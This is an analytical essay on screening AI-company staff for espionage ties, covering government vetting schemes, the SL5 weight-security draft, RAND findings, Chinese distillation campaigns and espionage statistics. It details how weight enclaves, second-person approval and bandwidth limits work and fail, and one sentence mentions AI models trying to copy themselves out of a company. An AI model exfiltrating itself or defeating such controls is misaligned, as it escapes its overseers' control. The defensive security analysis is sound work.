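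Those four words are all the memorandum contains on vetting. They could mean briefings on how Chinese recruiters approach engineers, or they could mean that an agency checks a candidate's name against classified files and gives the company a yes or no. The name check would be more useful against concealed ties, but the company would have to act on a warning it could not examine or explain to the candidate. State privacy law may also limit what the company can send to the agency.

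The memorandum also doesn't settle whether to screen by state affiliation or nationality, because it sets no criterion. An agency could help one company look for Chinese contracts and another look for Chinese passports. The memorandum creates no legal right that a rejected candidate could use to challenge the result.

It is unclear how much help with vetting has followed. In *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, Lotz (2026) reports a December NSA statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people". In the statement, the agency said it was working with the labs on defence but did not mention vetting.

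### Schemes that governments already use

Governments have more experience screening students and publicly funded scientists than screening private employees. Their schemes differ in whether nationality is a factor.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Does the person's nationality count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Proclamation 10043 | Graduate students and researchers seeking student or exchange visas | Yes, only Chinese nationals are covered | In force since June 2020 |
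| US disclosure and talent-programme rules | Senior researchers on federal grants | No | In force; the National Science Foundation added new limits in October 2026 |
| Canada's named research organisations | Researchers on federal grants in sensitive fields | No | Applies to funding calls since May 2024 |
| Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive fields | Yes, it decides who must apply | In force since 2007 |
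| Dutch knowledge-security screening | Researchers and master's students seeking access to sensitive technology | Not by design | Draft law published in 2025 |

Proclamation 10043, *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (Executive Office of the President, 2020), applies to Chinese nationals with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. It is more targeted than a ban on all Chinese students, but it still depends on nationality as well as ties. A Chinese graduate of a military-linked laboratory normally cannot get a student visa for a doctorate, whereas a German who worked in the same laboratory can. The proclamation also sets no time limit on ties, so someone who studied at such an institution 15 years ago is covered in the same way as someone employed there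 today.

The exceptions are fairly broad and include permanent residents, the spouses of American citizens, and people in fields that would not help the Chinese military. The proclamation does not cover work visas, so an AI company could still hire a researcher whom a university could not admit.

The government used the proclamation quickly, revoking more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Applicants struggled to find out which ties counted. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* told students that Homeland Security had not published its criteria, and that students turned away at the border suspected officers of judging them by their undergraduate university. The PIE News describes a doctoral student working on AI in transport who had lived in the United States since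 2018. She visited her family in China in her fifth year, was refused a visa to return and had to continue her course remotely.

In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies, which gave applicants a somewhat better idea of which companies count. The list now has 188 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to any of them may lead to a visa denial, although some have few or no military contracts. The Pentagon says it included Alibaba because the company is affiliated with China's industry ministry, and Alibaba is suing. The law firm advises people who worked at an unlisted company to ask it whether it meets any of the legal criteria, such as holding a military production licence, though few companies seem likely to give a former employee a frank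 answer.

The American rules on research grants are closer to a true affiliation rule. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, from January 2021, directed research funding agencies to collect information about applicants' outside jobs, appointments, funding and talent-programme contracts. The CHIPS and Science Act then required agencies to keep members of malign talent programmes off the projects they fund. Researchers must certify, when they apply and every year afterwards, that they do not belong to one. The ban covers a programme if it has the kind of terms described above and its sponsor is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is on a government list. It therefore depends on the sponsor's country rather than the researcher's citizenship. The act also forbids agencies to discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin when they enforce these rules.

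Since October 2026 the National Science Foundation has gone further. According to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026), the agency now bars senior researchers on projects it funds from collaborating with, holding posts at or taking money from organisations on US restricted lists. The lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and institutes, and the journal *Science* reported that the policy would therefore rule out almost all collaboration with Chinese scientists on these projects. This is still an affiliation rule, because it excludes an American professor at a listed university in China but not a Chinese national at a university in Ohio. For scientists who live in China, though, it is close to a ban on the whole country.

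The Pentagon has a separate list of institutions for the research it funds, and in July it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* for the following week. Researchers with Pentagon funding face restrictions on working with either university, its staff or its equipment. Shanghai Jiao Tong has trained many AI researchers. If an AI company used the list to screen applicants' education, it would flag any of them who applied, even though the Pentagon made the list for a different purpose.

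Canada's scheme avoids that mistake by looking at current ties. Researchers with a named role in a federal grant application must attest that they meet the rules, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The government will not fund a project that would advance a sensitive technology while any of these researchers is affiliated with a listed organisation or receives money or other support from one. The Academica Group's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships* describes the test as an ongoing affiliation. Such a project could therefore be funded with a Harbin graduate who has cut his links with the institute, but not with a Canadian-born professor who holds a part-time post there.

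Sanctions Checklist's *Canadian Sanctions List* counts 238 organisations on the Canadian list, of which 196 are Chinese, 30 Iranian and 12 Russian. OpenSanctions' *Named Research Organizations* notes that the list restricts organisations only under the grant policy. The list omits the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which is on a US sanctions list. Public Safety Canada (2024) says one reason is that the Canadian list is for fields in which researchers exchange information freely, whereas the public health agency would already regulate work with the institute's high-security laboratories. An organisation's absence from the list therefore does not mean that Canadian officials consider it safe.

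Britain uses nationality to choose whom to screen and then looks mainly at the person's background. Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive fields need a certificate from the Foreign Office, unless they come from the EU or certain allied countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. Applicants describe their past studies, jobs, funding and planned research. In 2023 the *Guardian* reported that refusals of Chinese applicants had risen from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022, though the government had extended the scheme in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students. British citizens do not have to apply, so the scheme would miss a British researcher with ties like Lieber's.

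The Dutch government has a legal reason to avoid that approach. It once barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear courses and sites, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. The draft law that the education ministry published in April 2025 is what the government calls country-neutral. Officials would check anyone seeking access to a sensitive technology for risky ties to foreign states. The ministry expected to screen about 8,000 people a year, a large number for a country of 18 million.

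## The case for the same checks on every employee

The Dutch draft law would apply the same check to applicants from every country, but officials would still look for ties to foreign states. Supporters of uniform checks focus instead on what could be stolen. A company may not know which of its 5,000 employees would help a rival, but it knows where its model weights are, who can access them and what it takes to copy them. It can make copying difficult for everyone and watch for attempts.

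With this approach, the thief's motive matters much less. A limit on copying works equally well against an engineer threatened by a foreign service, one who wants money and one angry about a missed promotion. It also works against a hacker who has stolen an honest employee's password. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company, which it treats as a form of insider threat. Background checks on staff don't stop the hacker or the model.

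In a June 2026 argument over screening researchers for foreign-government ties, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, prioritized basic security. Susan Zhang, who helped build Meta's OPT language models, called talk of coercion risk a cover for bias.

Someone who takes Chinese coercion seriously can agree with Brundage's point, which is about priorities. Zhang questions the motives of people who raise the risk. She may be right about some of them, but the Chinese government does put pressure on people through their relatives, whatever those motives are. Her charge is stronger against the choice of target, because the argument about AI companies is mostly about Chinese staff, while Freedom House attributed 78% of the cases it counted to governments other than China's.

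*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides some support for Brundage's order of priorities. They asked experts how feasible various methods of theft are for attackers of different abilities. The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These methods depend on mistakes by the company, many of which it can correct without investigating anyone's background.

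### Protecting the weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out the general approach and called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. It defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to Security Level 5 (SL5), which might plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Such an operation could involve 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion.

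The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest security level into something a company could build. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, published in March 2026. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing, but neither company has necessarily adopted the draft.

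Suppose an engineer at a company that follows the draft wants to steal a model. The weights are in an isolated "weight enclave", inside a network with no outside connection. The enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so the engineer cannot open a terminal there and copy them. Operations on the weights need a second person's approval, and at least one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, which prevents the engineer from entering alone with a hard drive.

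An engineer who gets past all this still faces a deliberately slow connection out of the enclave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. Sending the whole model out would take nearly four months at full capacity, and someone would probably notice. This limit is appealing because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the engineer. But it slows honest work, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may make training a model across several sites infeasible.

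Approval by a second person fails if that person approves requests without reading them, or if the insider can choose a friend to do it. Companies can rotate approvers, which makes collusion harder but does little to prevent inattention.

The draft also sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by what they give access to, and vetting becomes stricter with each higher level.

| Sensitivity level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
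|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, approval by a second person |
| 5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special handling rules, restrictions after leaving |

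The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the US security clearance form, which covers foreign relatives, contacts and travel. Uniform checks like these therefore gather information about foreign ties from everyone in the same kind of job.

### Secrets that people can remember

Weights are large files in known places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues look at the harder problem of protecting the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. An engineer can explain a valuable technique over dinner or write it on a napkin, so a slow connection wouldn't stop the theft. A thief can also eavesdrop. Ma reports that prosecutors accuse the OpenAI engineer arrested in October of planting a listening device in a conference room.

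The main remedy is to separate projects so that nobody knows all the important techniques. At the third of RAND's five levels, a company keeps a list of who belongs to each project and uses software that learns how each person normally works. If someone who usually opens ten files a day opens 500, the software alerts an investigator. At the fourth level, opening the most sensitive material requires two people. Managers can also give different people slightly different versions of a document, so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to its source. Compulsory holidays help because whoever fills in for an insider may notice something odd.

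Departures need particular care because a company cannot take back what a leaver remembers. It can close the person's accounts, collect their devices, check for unusual downloads and remind them what the non-disclosure agreement covers. Separating projects limits how much each leaver knows, but it also makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different teams. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong protection would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

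Separation also limits the damage from a spy whom a foreign service has trained and placed in the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such spies are difficult to detect, since they may have spotless records and behave normally for years. At their highest level they would restrict certain techniques to people cleared by a single country's government and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. This is a nationality rule, and a broader one than the senators want, because an American company applying it would exclude Canadians as well as Chinese nationals.

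This complicates the case for uniform checks. The RAND team describe what each level of protection would require, but they do not recommend that every company reach the highest one, and they allow an "equivalent verification process" in place of a clearance. Supporters can argue that a company needs the government's investigative files, which it could perhaps get without a citizenship requirement. But no such process exists yet for an AI company's foreign staff.

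### What AI companies do now

AI companies have adopted parts of this approach, though outsiders know little about how well those parts work. Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026, fewer than either Anthropic or OpenAI, according to figures Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Anthropic had hired only nine in 2024. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to Ma.

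Some of the new staff watch their own colleagues. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its private meeting rooms separate from those visitors use.

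Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI said it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously. Neither company said in its statement whether it considers an employee's nationality, and a company could use the same access controls with any of the three vetting rules.

Checks on every employee ought to include executives, who have a lot of access and can often get exceptions made for themselves. A system designed mainly around new recruits would miss this important risk. Ma cites advice from Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, that companies should give other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen.

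### Theft that needs no employee

Another argument for putting basic security first is that rivals can take a great deal without recruiting anyone. In their September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

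American companies restrict access from China, so the Chinese companies used intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

Anthropic says the campaigns it detected made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also produce. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

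The agencies recommend that companies look for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and share their findings with each other. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful to them.

Hackers can also gain access by deceiving employees. DiMolfetta's *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (2026) describes how hackers impersonated other people to approach American policy researchers, then tried to get into their cloud accounts. The same trick could also work on engineers with access to model weights.

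Vetting employees, by whatever rule, can therefore deal with only part of the problem. That part may still be large, because distillation cannot reach a model that the company has not released. Insiders may also become more valuable to Chinese developers if companies get better at blocking distillation. A limit on copying weights stops hackers as well as employees, but distillation needs separate defences.

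### Objections to treating everyone alike

Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April that an AI company's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher. He thinks Chinese law leaves Chinese nationals little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands. If he is even partly right, a company that ignores nationality is discarding information about risk.

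One reply is that this information is worth less when the controls are good. The earlier calculation weighed the extra risk of theft from a candidate, (p − q) × L, against V, the cost of settling for the second choice. Now let c be the share of attempted thefts that the company's controls stop. Excluding the candidate then pays only if

(p − q) × (1 − c) × L > V.

With the same invented figures and no controls, excluding a candidate was justified if they added more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attempted theft. That threshold rises to 1 in 1,000 if controls stop nine attempts in ten, and to 1 in 100 if they stop 99 in 100. Once controls are effective enough, the difference in risk between candidates no longer justifies turning away the better researcher.

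No company knows its own c, though, and a trained spy would presumably get past the controls more often than an amateur. The value of c is also likely to be much lower for techniques that people can memorise than for weights. The reply is therefore strongest for the weights, the asset that most worries supporters of a nationality rule.

Uniform checks can also cover foreign pressure without asking about nationality. Under the SL5 draft, everyone from the third level up reports foreign contacts, wherever they were born. But a reviewer then has to decide whether parents in Wuhan are more worrying than parents in Toronto. If so, the company is screening people by their ties to particular countries, even though it asks everyone the same questions. Otherwise, it has collected a lot of private information that it will hardly use.

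Just Security accepts the first of these outcomes. It proposes that the access a job gives should determine how closely to screen someone, and that contacts and conduct should then decide most cases. A strictly uniform system would be illegal for some jobs anyway, because American employers need a licence to give Chinese nationals certain controlled technology.

Checking everyone also takes a lot of work. A company with 5,000 employees that rescreened each of them every 18 months would have to complete about 13 reviews every working day. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced investigators exceeds supply. If investigators spend time screening the billing department, they have less time for people who might really be working for a foreign state.

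The tiers resolve much of this objection, because most reviews would be brief and the company would interview only people in the top two tiers. If 100 of the 5,000 people were in those tiers, investigators could spend several days a year on each of them. A nationality rule might save some of that time, but the company would still have to investigate the Americans and other foreigners who remained. The SL5 draft may require too much in the lowest tier, where even someone with ordinary office access has to complete a form modelled on the one for security clearances.

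Some uniform checks apply before a person has access, so the objection that they act only afterwards is partly mistaken. The SL5 draft normally requires screening first, with extra safeguards for anyone who starts work before it is finished. Some of the later controls, including the second approval and the slow connection, also prevent theft, but logs and behaviour monitoring may reveal a theft only after it has happened. Just Security recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses, partly because people who know about the logging may be less willing to risk a theft.

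A company may need help from the government even if it screens carefully. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering personnel as well as hardware, software and buildings.

Timing is also a difficulty. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. Until then, a company that relies on access controls will have weaker ones than the draft describes, and it will still have to decide who gets access to the weights.

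## Who has been caught stealing technology

A company deciding who may handle its model weights would like to know what sort of person steals technology. Several researchers and government bodies have collected American cases, but they classify them differently. Some count cases by the country that gained from the theft, and others by the country the thief came from. A few try to determine whether a government directed the theft, or why the thief did it.

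A single case can be classified differently by beneficiary and by citizenship. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, describes a spy ring run by Tai-Shen Kuo, a naturalised American who owned a furniture import business. Kuo obtained information from two Pentagon employees with Top Secret clearances and sent it to a handler in China, partly through Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national with a green card. China benefited and a Chinese official directed the operation. But one of the Pentagon employees, Gregg Bergersen, believed the information was going to Taiwan and hoped for a lucrative job at a consulting firm that Kuo said he was setting up. A count by beneficiary would attribute all four people to China, although three were Americans and one was a Chinese national.

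### The largest set of cases by birthplace

The most useful figures on spies' countries of origin come from Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied on the government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. He included people awaiting trial or on the run as well as those convicted, and when in doubt he counted someone as a spy. He left out hackers working from abroad and people who faced only lawsuits from companies.

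Of the 1,485 identified spies, 583 were born in the United States and 184 in China. Nowrasteh estimates that the yearly chance of being an identified spy was about 1 in 404,000 for people born in China, 1 in 2.2 million for all foreign-born people and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. The rate for people born in China was about 32 times the native-born rate.

More than half of the total, 815 people, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, which bans exporting weapons and related technology without a permit. Of these, 281 had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh accepts that many of the 815 were not spies in any ordinary sense, so he also gives figures without them. The last column of the table covers only spying on private organisations. The rates in that column are calculated from his counts and the populations he used, and do not appear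 in his study.

| | All cases | Without arms-export cases | Commercial only, without arms-export cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,485 | 670 | 396 |
| Born in the United States | 583 | 296 | 157 |
| Born in China | 184 | 121 | 85 |
| Spied for China | 276 | 175 | 109 |
| Spied for China and born there | 171 | 112 | 79 |
| Yearly rate, China-born | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 614,000 | 1 in 874,000 |
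| Yearly rate, native-born | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million | 1 in 49 million |

Leaving out the arms exporters lowers every rate but widens the relative gap. The China-born rate becomes 42 times the native-born rate, and 56 times for commercial spying. Nowrasteh found that, from 2010 onwards, people from China made up about half of the offenders for the offences closest to what AI companies fear (economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and conspiracy to steal them).

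These figures support the senators' view that the risk is not spread evenly, but they are a poor guide to the risk a particular employee poses. Nowrasteh recorded birthplace, so his China-born group includes both Chinese nationals and naturalised Americans. In this period prosecutors charged Xiaorong You, a China-born chemist accused of stealing the formula for a coating used inside drink cans. She was an American citizen, so a rule about Chinese nationals would not have stopped her.

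The populations used to calculate the rates are also a problem. Nowrasteh added every temporary arrival from China to the number of residents, so even a tourist who stayed a week lowers the China-born rate. The native-born population includes children, retired people and many others who never see a trade secret. An AI company needs to compare China-born engineers with native-born ones, which his tables don't allow. The data also end in 2019, before AI models became an obvious target for theft.

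### Who steals for China

Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's data who spied for China, 171 (62%) were born in China, 65 in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. (He writes that 111 were born outside China, but the figures in his table add up to 105.) Fifty-eight were white Americans. The share born in China was higher among commercial spies, at 79 of 109 (72%).

To get these numbers, Nowrasteh had to assume that a foreign-born spy was working for their country of birth unless he found evidence to the contrary. This probably makes the overlap between being born in China and spying for China look somewhat larger than it was.

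His figures do not support suspicion based on descent. People of Chinese descent made up 0.9% of the native-born spies (five of 583), slightly less than their share of the population.

China's part in technology theft looks much larger in prosecutors' figures than in Nowrasteh's data, where China was the beneficiary for 28% of the commercial spies. The Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of all trade secret cases had "at least some nexus to China".

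Both can be right, because "economic espionage" has a narrow legal meaning. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines it as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. An American who takes a formula to an American competitor commits a different offence, theft of trade secrets. So the 80% figure means that when prosecutors accuse someone of stealing for a foreign state, the state is usually China. It does not measure China's share of all thefts or the share of thieves who are Chinese nationals. It also includes people no employer could have vetted, such as the four members of the Chinese military charged in 2020 with hacking the credit agency Equifax.

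The 60% figure is based on an even looser link. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the department, described it as "at least a geographical nexus", according to The Washington Times (2020). An engineer who steals files before taking a private job in Shanghai might be counted even if no Chinese official knew of the theft.

The percentages also depend on the years chosen, so they are best read as rough averages. ITIF's *More Than 90 Percent of US Economic Espionage Prosecutions Involve China* (2020) cites Department of Justice figures for 2011 to 2018 of more than 90% for economic espionage and more than two-thirds for trade secrets. In November 2021 the Department of Justice (2021) was still giving 80% and 60%, with the same wording as 16 months earlier.

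### Whether the Chinese government was behind it

A theft can benefit a government that did not request it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States and tried to identify who carried out each one. The incidents run from 2000 to 2023, according to the Eastern Europe Studies Centre. Where CSIS could identify the people involved and their intent, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% involved private Chinese citizens and 10% involved others, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Hacking accounted for 46% of incidents, so many of the government employees probably worked from China.

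CSIS concludes that nationality helps predict espionage and ethnicity does not. It sees Chinese nationals who come to work or study as promising recruits for Beijing because many plan to return to China or have close family there, and it thinks Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. The CSIS survey cannot establish by itself that nationality helps predict espionage, because it covers only Chinese espionage and has no figures on how many Chinese nationals there are or how often other people steal. Nowrasteh's data support the conclusion about ethnicity for people born in the United States. CSIS's own list gives reasons to doubt it for naturalised citizens, since the list includes Kuo, You and Kun Shan Chun, an FBI employee with a Top Secret clearance who gave a Chinese official information about the bureau's surveillance methods.

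The list also contains duplicates and at least one error. An attack on 23 gas pipeline companies appears under both June 2012 and February 2013, and the former CIA officer Jerry Lee appears under both 2012 and 2019. CSIS says prosecutors indicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber for attempted theft of biological research, but they actually charged him with false statements and tax offences. CSIS calls the list "more anecdotal than we would like", and its percentages are best treated as approximate.

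Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, sees state involvement more often than CSIS does. According to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025), he has documented 855 cases and attributes half of them to the Ministry of State Security and almost 30% to the military. The rest involve state-owned companies, universities and front companies, among others. His figures and CSIS's do not necessarily conflict, since a private citizen can work for the ministry, but they give very different impressions of how much theft is independent of the state.

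The National Law Review reports that, since 2014, China's theft of American intellectual property has shifted from hacking by the military to operations by the Ministry of State Security that focus on insiders. If so, older cases understate the risk from employees.

### Greed and new jobs

Many thieves took what they stole to their next employer. CSIS's list includes these cases:

- Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, stole secrets about the Space Shuttle and military aircraft. Prosecutors determined that he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979.
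- Hong Meng, a DuPont researcher, shared the company's chemical processes with Peking University after accepting a post there.
- Robert O'Rourke allegedly downloaded data from an American maker of cast-iron products after accepting a similar job with a rival in China.
- David Yen Lee downloaded trade secrets from the paint company Valspar when he was about to become a vice-president at Nippon Paint in Shanghai.

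Only Chung's entry describes orders from the Chinese government. Nippon Paint was founded in Japan, so it is hard to see what the Chinese state would have gained from Lee's theft. O'Rourke and Lee look more like ambitious employees who took technology to have something to offer a new employer, which people also do when they move between American companies.

Nowrasteh's rules for naming a beneficiary can hide this similarity. He counts China as the beneficiary when a thief uses stolen secrets to start a company there, but counts the theft as personal gain when the thief starts the company in the United States, even though the motive may be the same.

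Which kind of theft is more common matters to an employer because they call for different defenses. Someone working under orders may have a tie to the state that an affiliation screen could find. But an employee who accepts a job in Shanghai after six years with the company had nothing to disclose when hired, so the company's best chance is to notice unusual downloads before they leave.

Two-thirds of the China-born people in Nowrasteh's data committed commercial rather than state espionage. In a Cato Institute commentary, he says these thefts rarely had anything to do with national security, and gives the drink-can coating and secrets about operating locomotives as examples. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from another Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues instead that hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised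 as collaboration belong to one elaborate system run by Beijing, which would make even the theft of a coating formula part of a national effort. The individual cases fit both accounts, because a government can benefit from a climate that rewards theft without ordering any particular theft.

### Americans who spy

The Pentagon's research centre on personnel security has kept a database of American spies for three decades. Herbig's study covers 209 who were active between 1947 and 2015. It includes only American citizens, so it cannot show how their risk compares with that of foreign nationals. For example, it includes the three Americans in Kuo's ring but not Kang.

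The study is more useful for comparing native-born and naturalised citizens. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 44 were born in the United States and 23 were naturalised. Naturalised citizens were well under a tenth of the population in those years, so they were over-represented. Divided loyalties were a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens and 13 of the 44 native-born. This supports the clearance system's practice of asking naturalised applicants about foreign ties.

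At least 22 of the 23 naturalised spies had foreign relatives, but so do most naturalised citizens who never spy, so having such relatives is of limited use in identifying spies.

Money was the most common main motive among the recent spies, at 28%, followed by divided loyalties at 22%. Yet 68% received no payment, in some cases because the FBI caught them first. About 60% volunteered. Of the 27 who were recruited, family members and friends recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16.

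Coercion seems to have played a small part. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising an earlier edition of Herbig's study from 2008, says that outside coercion was becoming less important as a motive. This counts against the argument that the main danger is pressure on relatives in China. But these spies worked for many countries, including Cuba and Iraq, and most had no family whom Beijing could threaten, so the finding may not apply to Chinese nationals in California.

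Twenty-nine of the 67 held no security clearance when they began. Across the whole study, people without a clearance most commonly got secrets through an accomplice who had access, often a spouse or friend. Vetting only the people who can reach the weights will not catch those without access, though it may still catch the accomplices they depend on.

### Newer counts

Several bodies have published more recent figures, but none fills the gap after 2019 in Nowrasteh's data. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Threat Snapshot* (2025) lists more than 60 cases on American soil in four years. It combines trade-secret theft with leaks of military information, harassment of dissidents and obstruction of justice, so the total is a poor measure of technology theft.

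Eftimiades's collection of Chinese espionage cases had 274 entries worldwide when The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) described it, and some 900 by April 2025, according to SpyCast's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025). Researchers also find older cases as they keep looking, so the increase does not necessarily mean that China's spying tripled.

In 2026 the law firm Steptoe reported a growing number of economic espionage prosecutions, including the first conviction for stealing AI technology for a foreign adversary. The firm also cited an FBI warning that foreign agents now use AI-generated personas and fake consulting firms to recruit people online, and that some foreigners use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at American companies. A rule based on citizenship would do little to stop people using stolen American identities.

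### Thefts that nobody found

Every collection of cases depends on what investigators looked for and what victims reported. Nowrasteh found 17 China-born spies between 1990 and 2003 and 167 between 2004 and 2019. China probably spied more in the later period, but the American government was also looking harder. The Washington Times (2019) reported that analysts attributed the surge in prosecutions largely to better work by the Justice Department. According to WITA's *Chinese theft of trade secrets on the rise*, Hickey told CNBC that companies might be paying more attention or feeling more comfortable going to the police.

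Politics also affects who gets caught. Nowrasteh notes that the government rarely prosecuted Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, though it believed there was a good deal of it, and that Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, considered French commercial espionage a serious problem. Prosecutors may only deport or warn a friendly country's spy. Such spies never enter the records, which makes unfriendly countries' share of spying look larger.

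A group's recorded rate of theft is roughly the share of its members with access to secrets, times the share of those people who steal, times the chance that a thief gets caught. China-born people had a recorded rate of commercial spying 56 times that of native-born Americans. Suppose, for illustration, that they were five times as likely to work with trade secrets, and that a China-born thief was three times as likely to be caught. Those differences would account for a factor of 15, and China-born people with access would be just under four times as likely to steal as their native-born colleagues. With other plausible numbers, the remaining gap could be much larger or could almost disappear.

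The gap is so large that scrutiny seems unlikely to explain all of it, but nobody has measured either factor well enough to say how much scrutiny leaves unexplained. Researchers have tested for bias in whom prosecutors charge, but those tests miss thieves whom nobody investigated.

No one knows how much theft goes undetected. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). That would be roughly 730 a year, but the FBI made only 24 China-related arrests in fiscal 2019 (VOA, 2020). The two figures are from different years, and some suspects are hackers in China whom the FBI cannot arrest. Others are presumably innocent, and some guilty people will have escaped for lack of evidence. CSIS also left out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies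 accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property, most of which probably never led to criminal charges.

The people who get caught are unlikely to be typical of those who steal. Nowrasteh thinks many Chinese commercial spies are scientists and engineers who know what is valuable but make amateurish mistakes when they take it. Trained spies make fewer mistakes and can go undetected for a long time. Chung had been working for China for about 29 years when prosecutors charged him in 2008. A company can therefore learn much more from the records about engineers who download files before changing jobs than about agents whom a foreign service has trained and placed in the company.

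## Spying and theft cases at AI and chip companies

Whether vetting would have stopped a thief depends partly on when the theft began and what the employer could have found out when it hired them. Case collections like Nowrasteh's rarely record either. Trial evidence or criminal charges give at least part of the timeline for several recent cases at AI and chip companies.

### Linwei Ding at Google

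Ding is a Chinese national who moved to California at 23, earned a master's degree there and worked for two American chip-design companies before joining Google in May 2019. The Wire China's detailed account of his trial does not mention him working for the Chinese state or receiving money from it in those years. About a year after joining Google, he was close to getting a green card.

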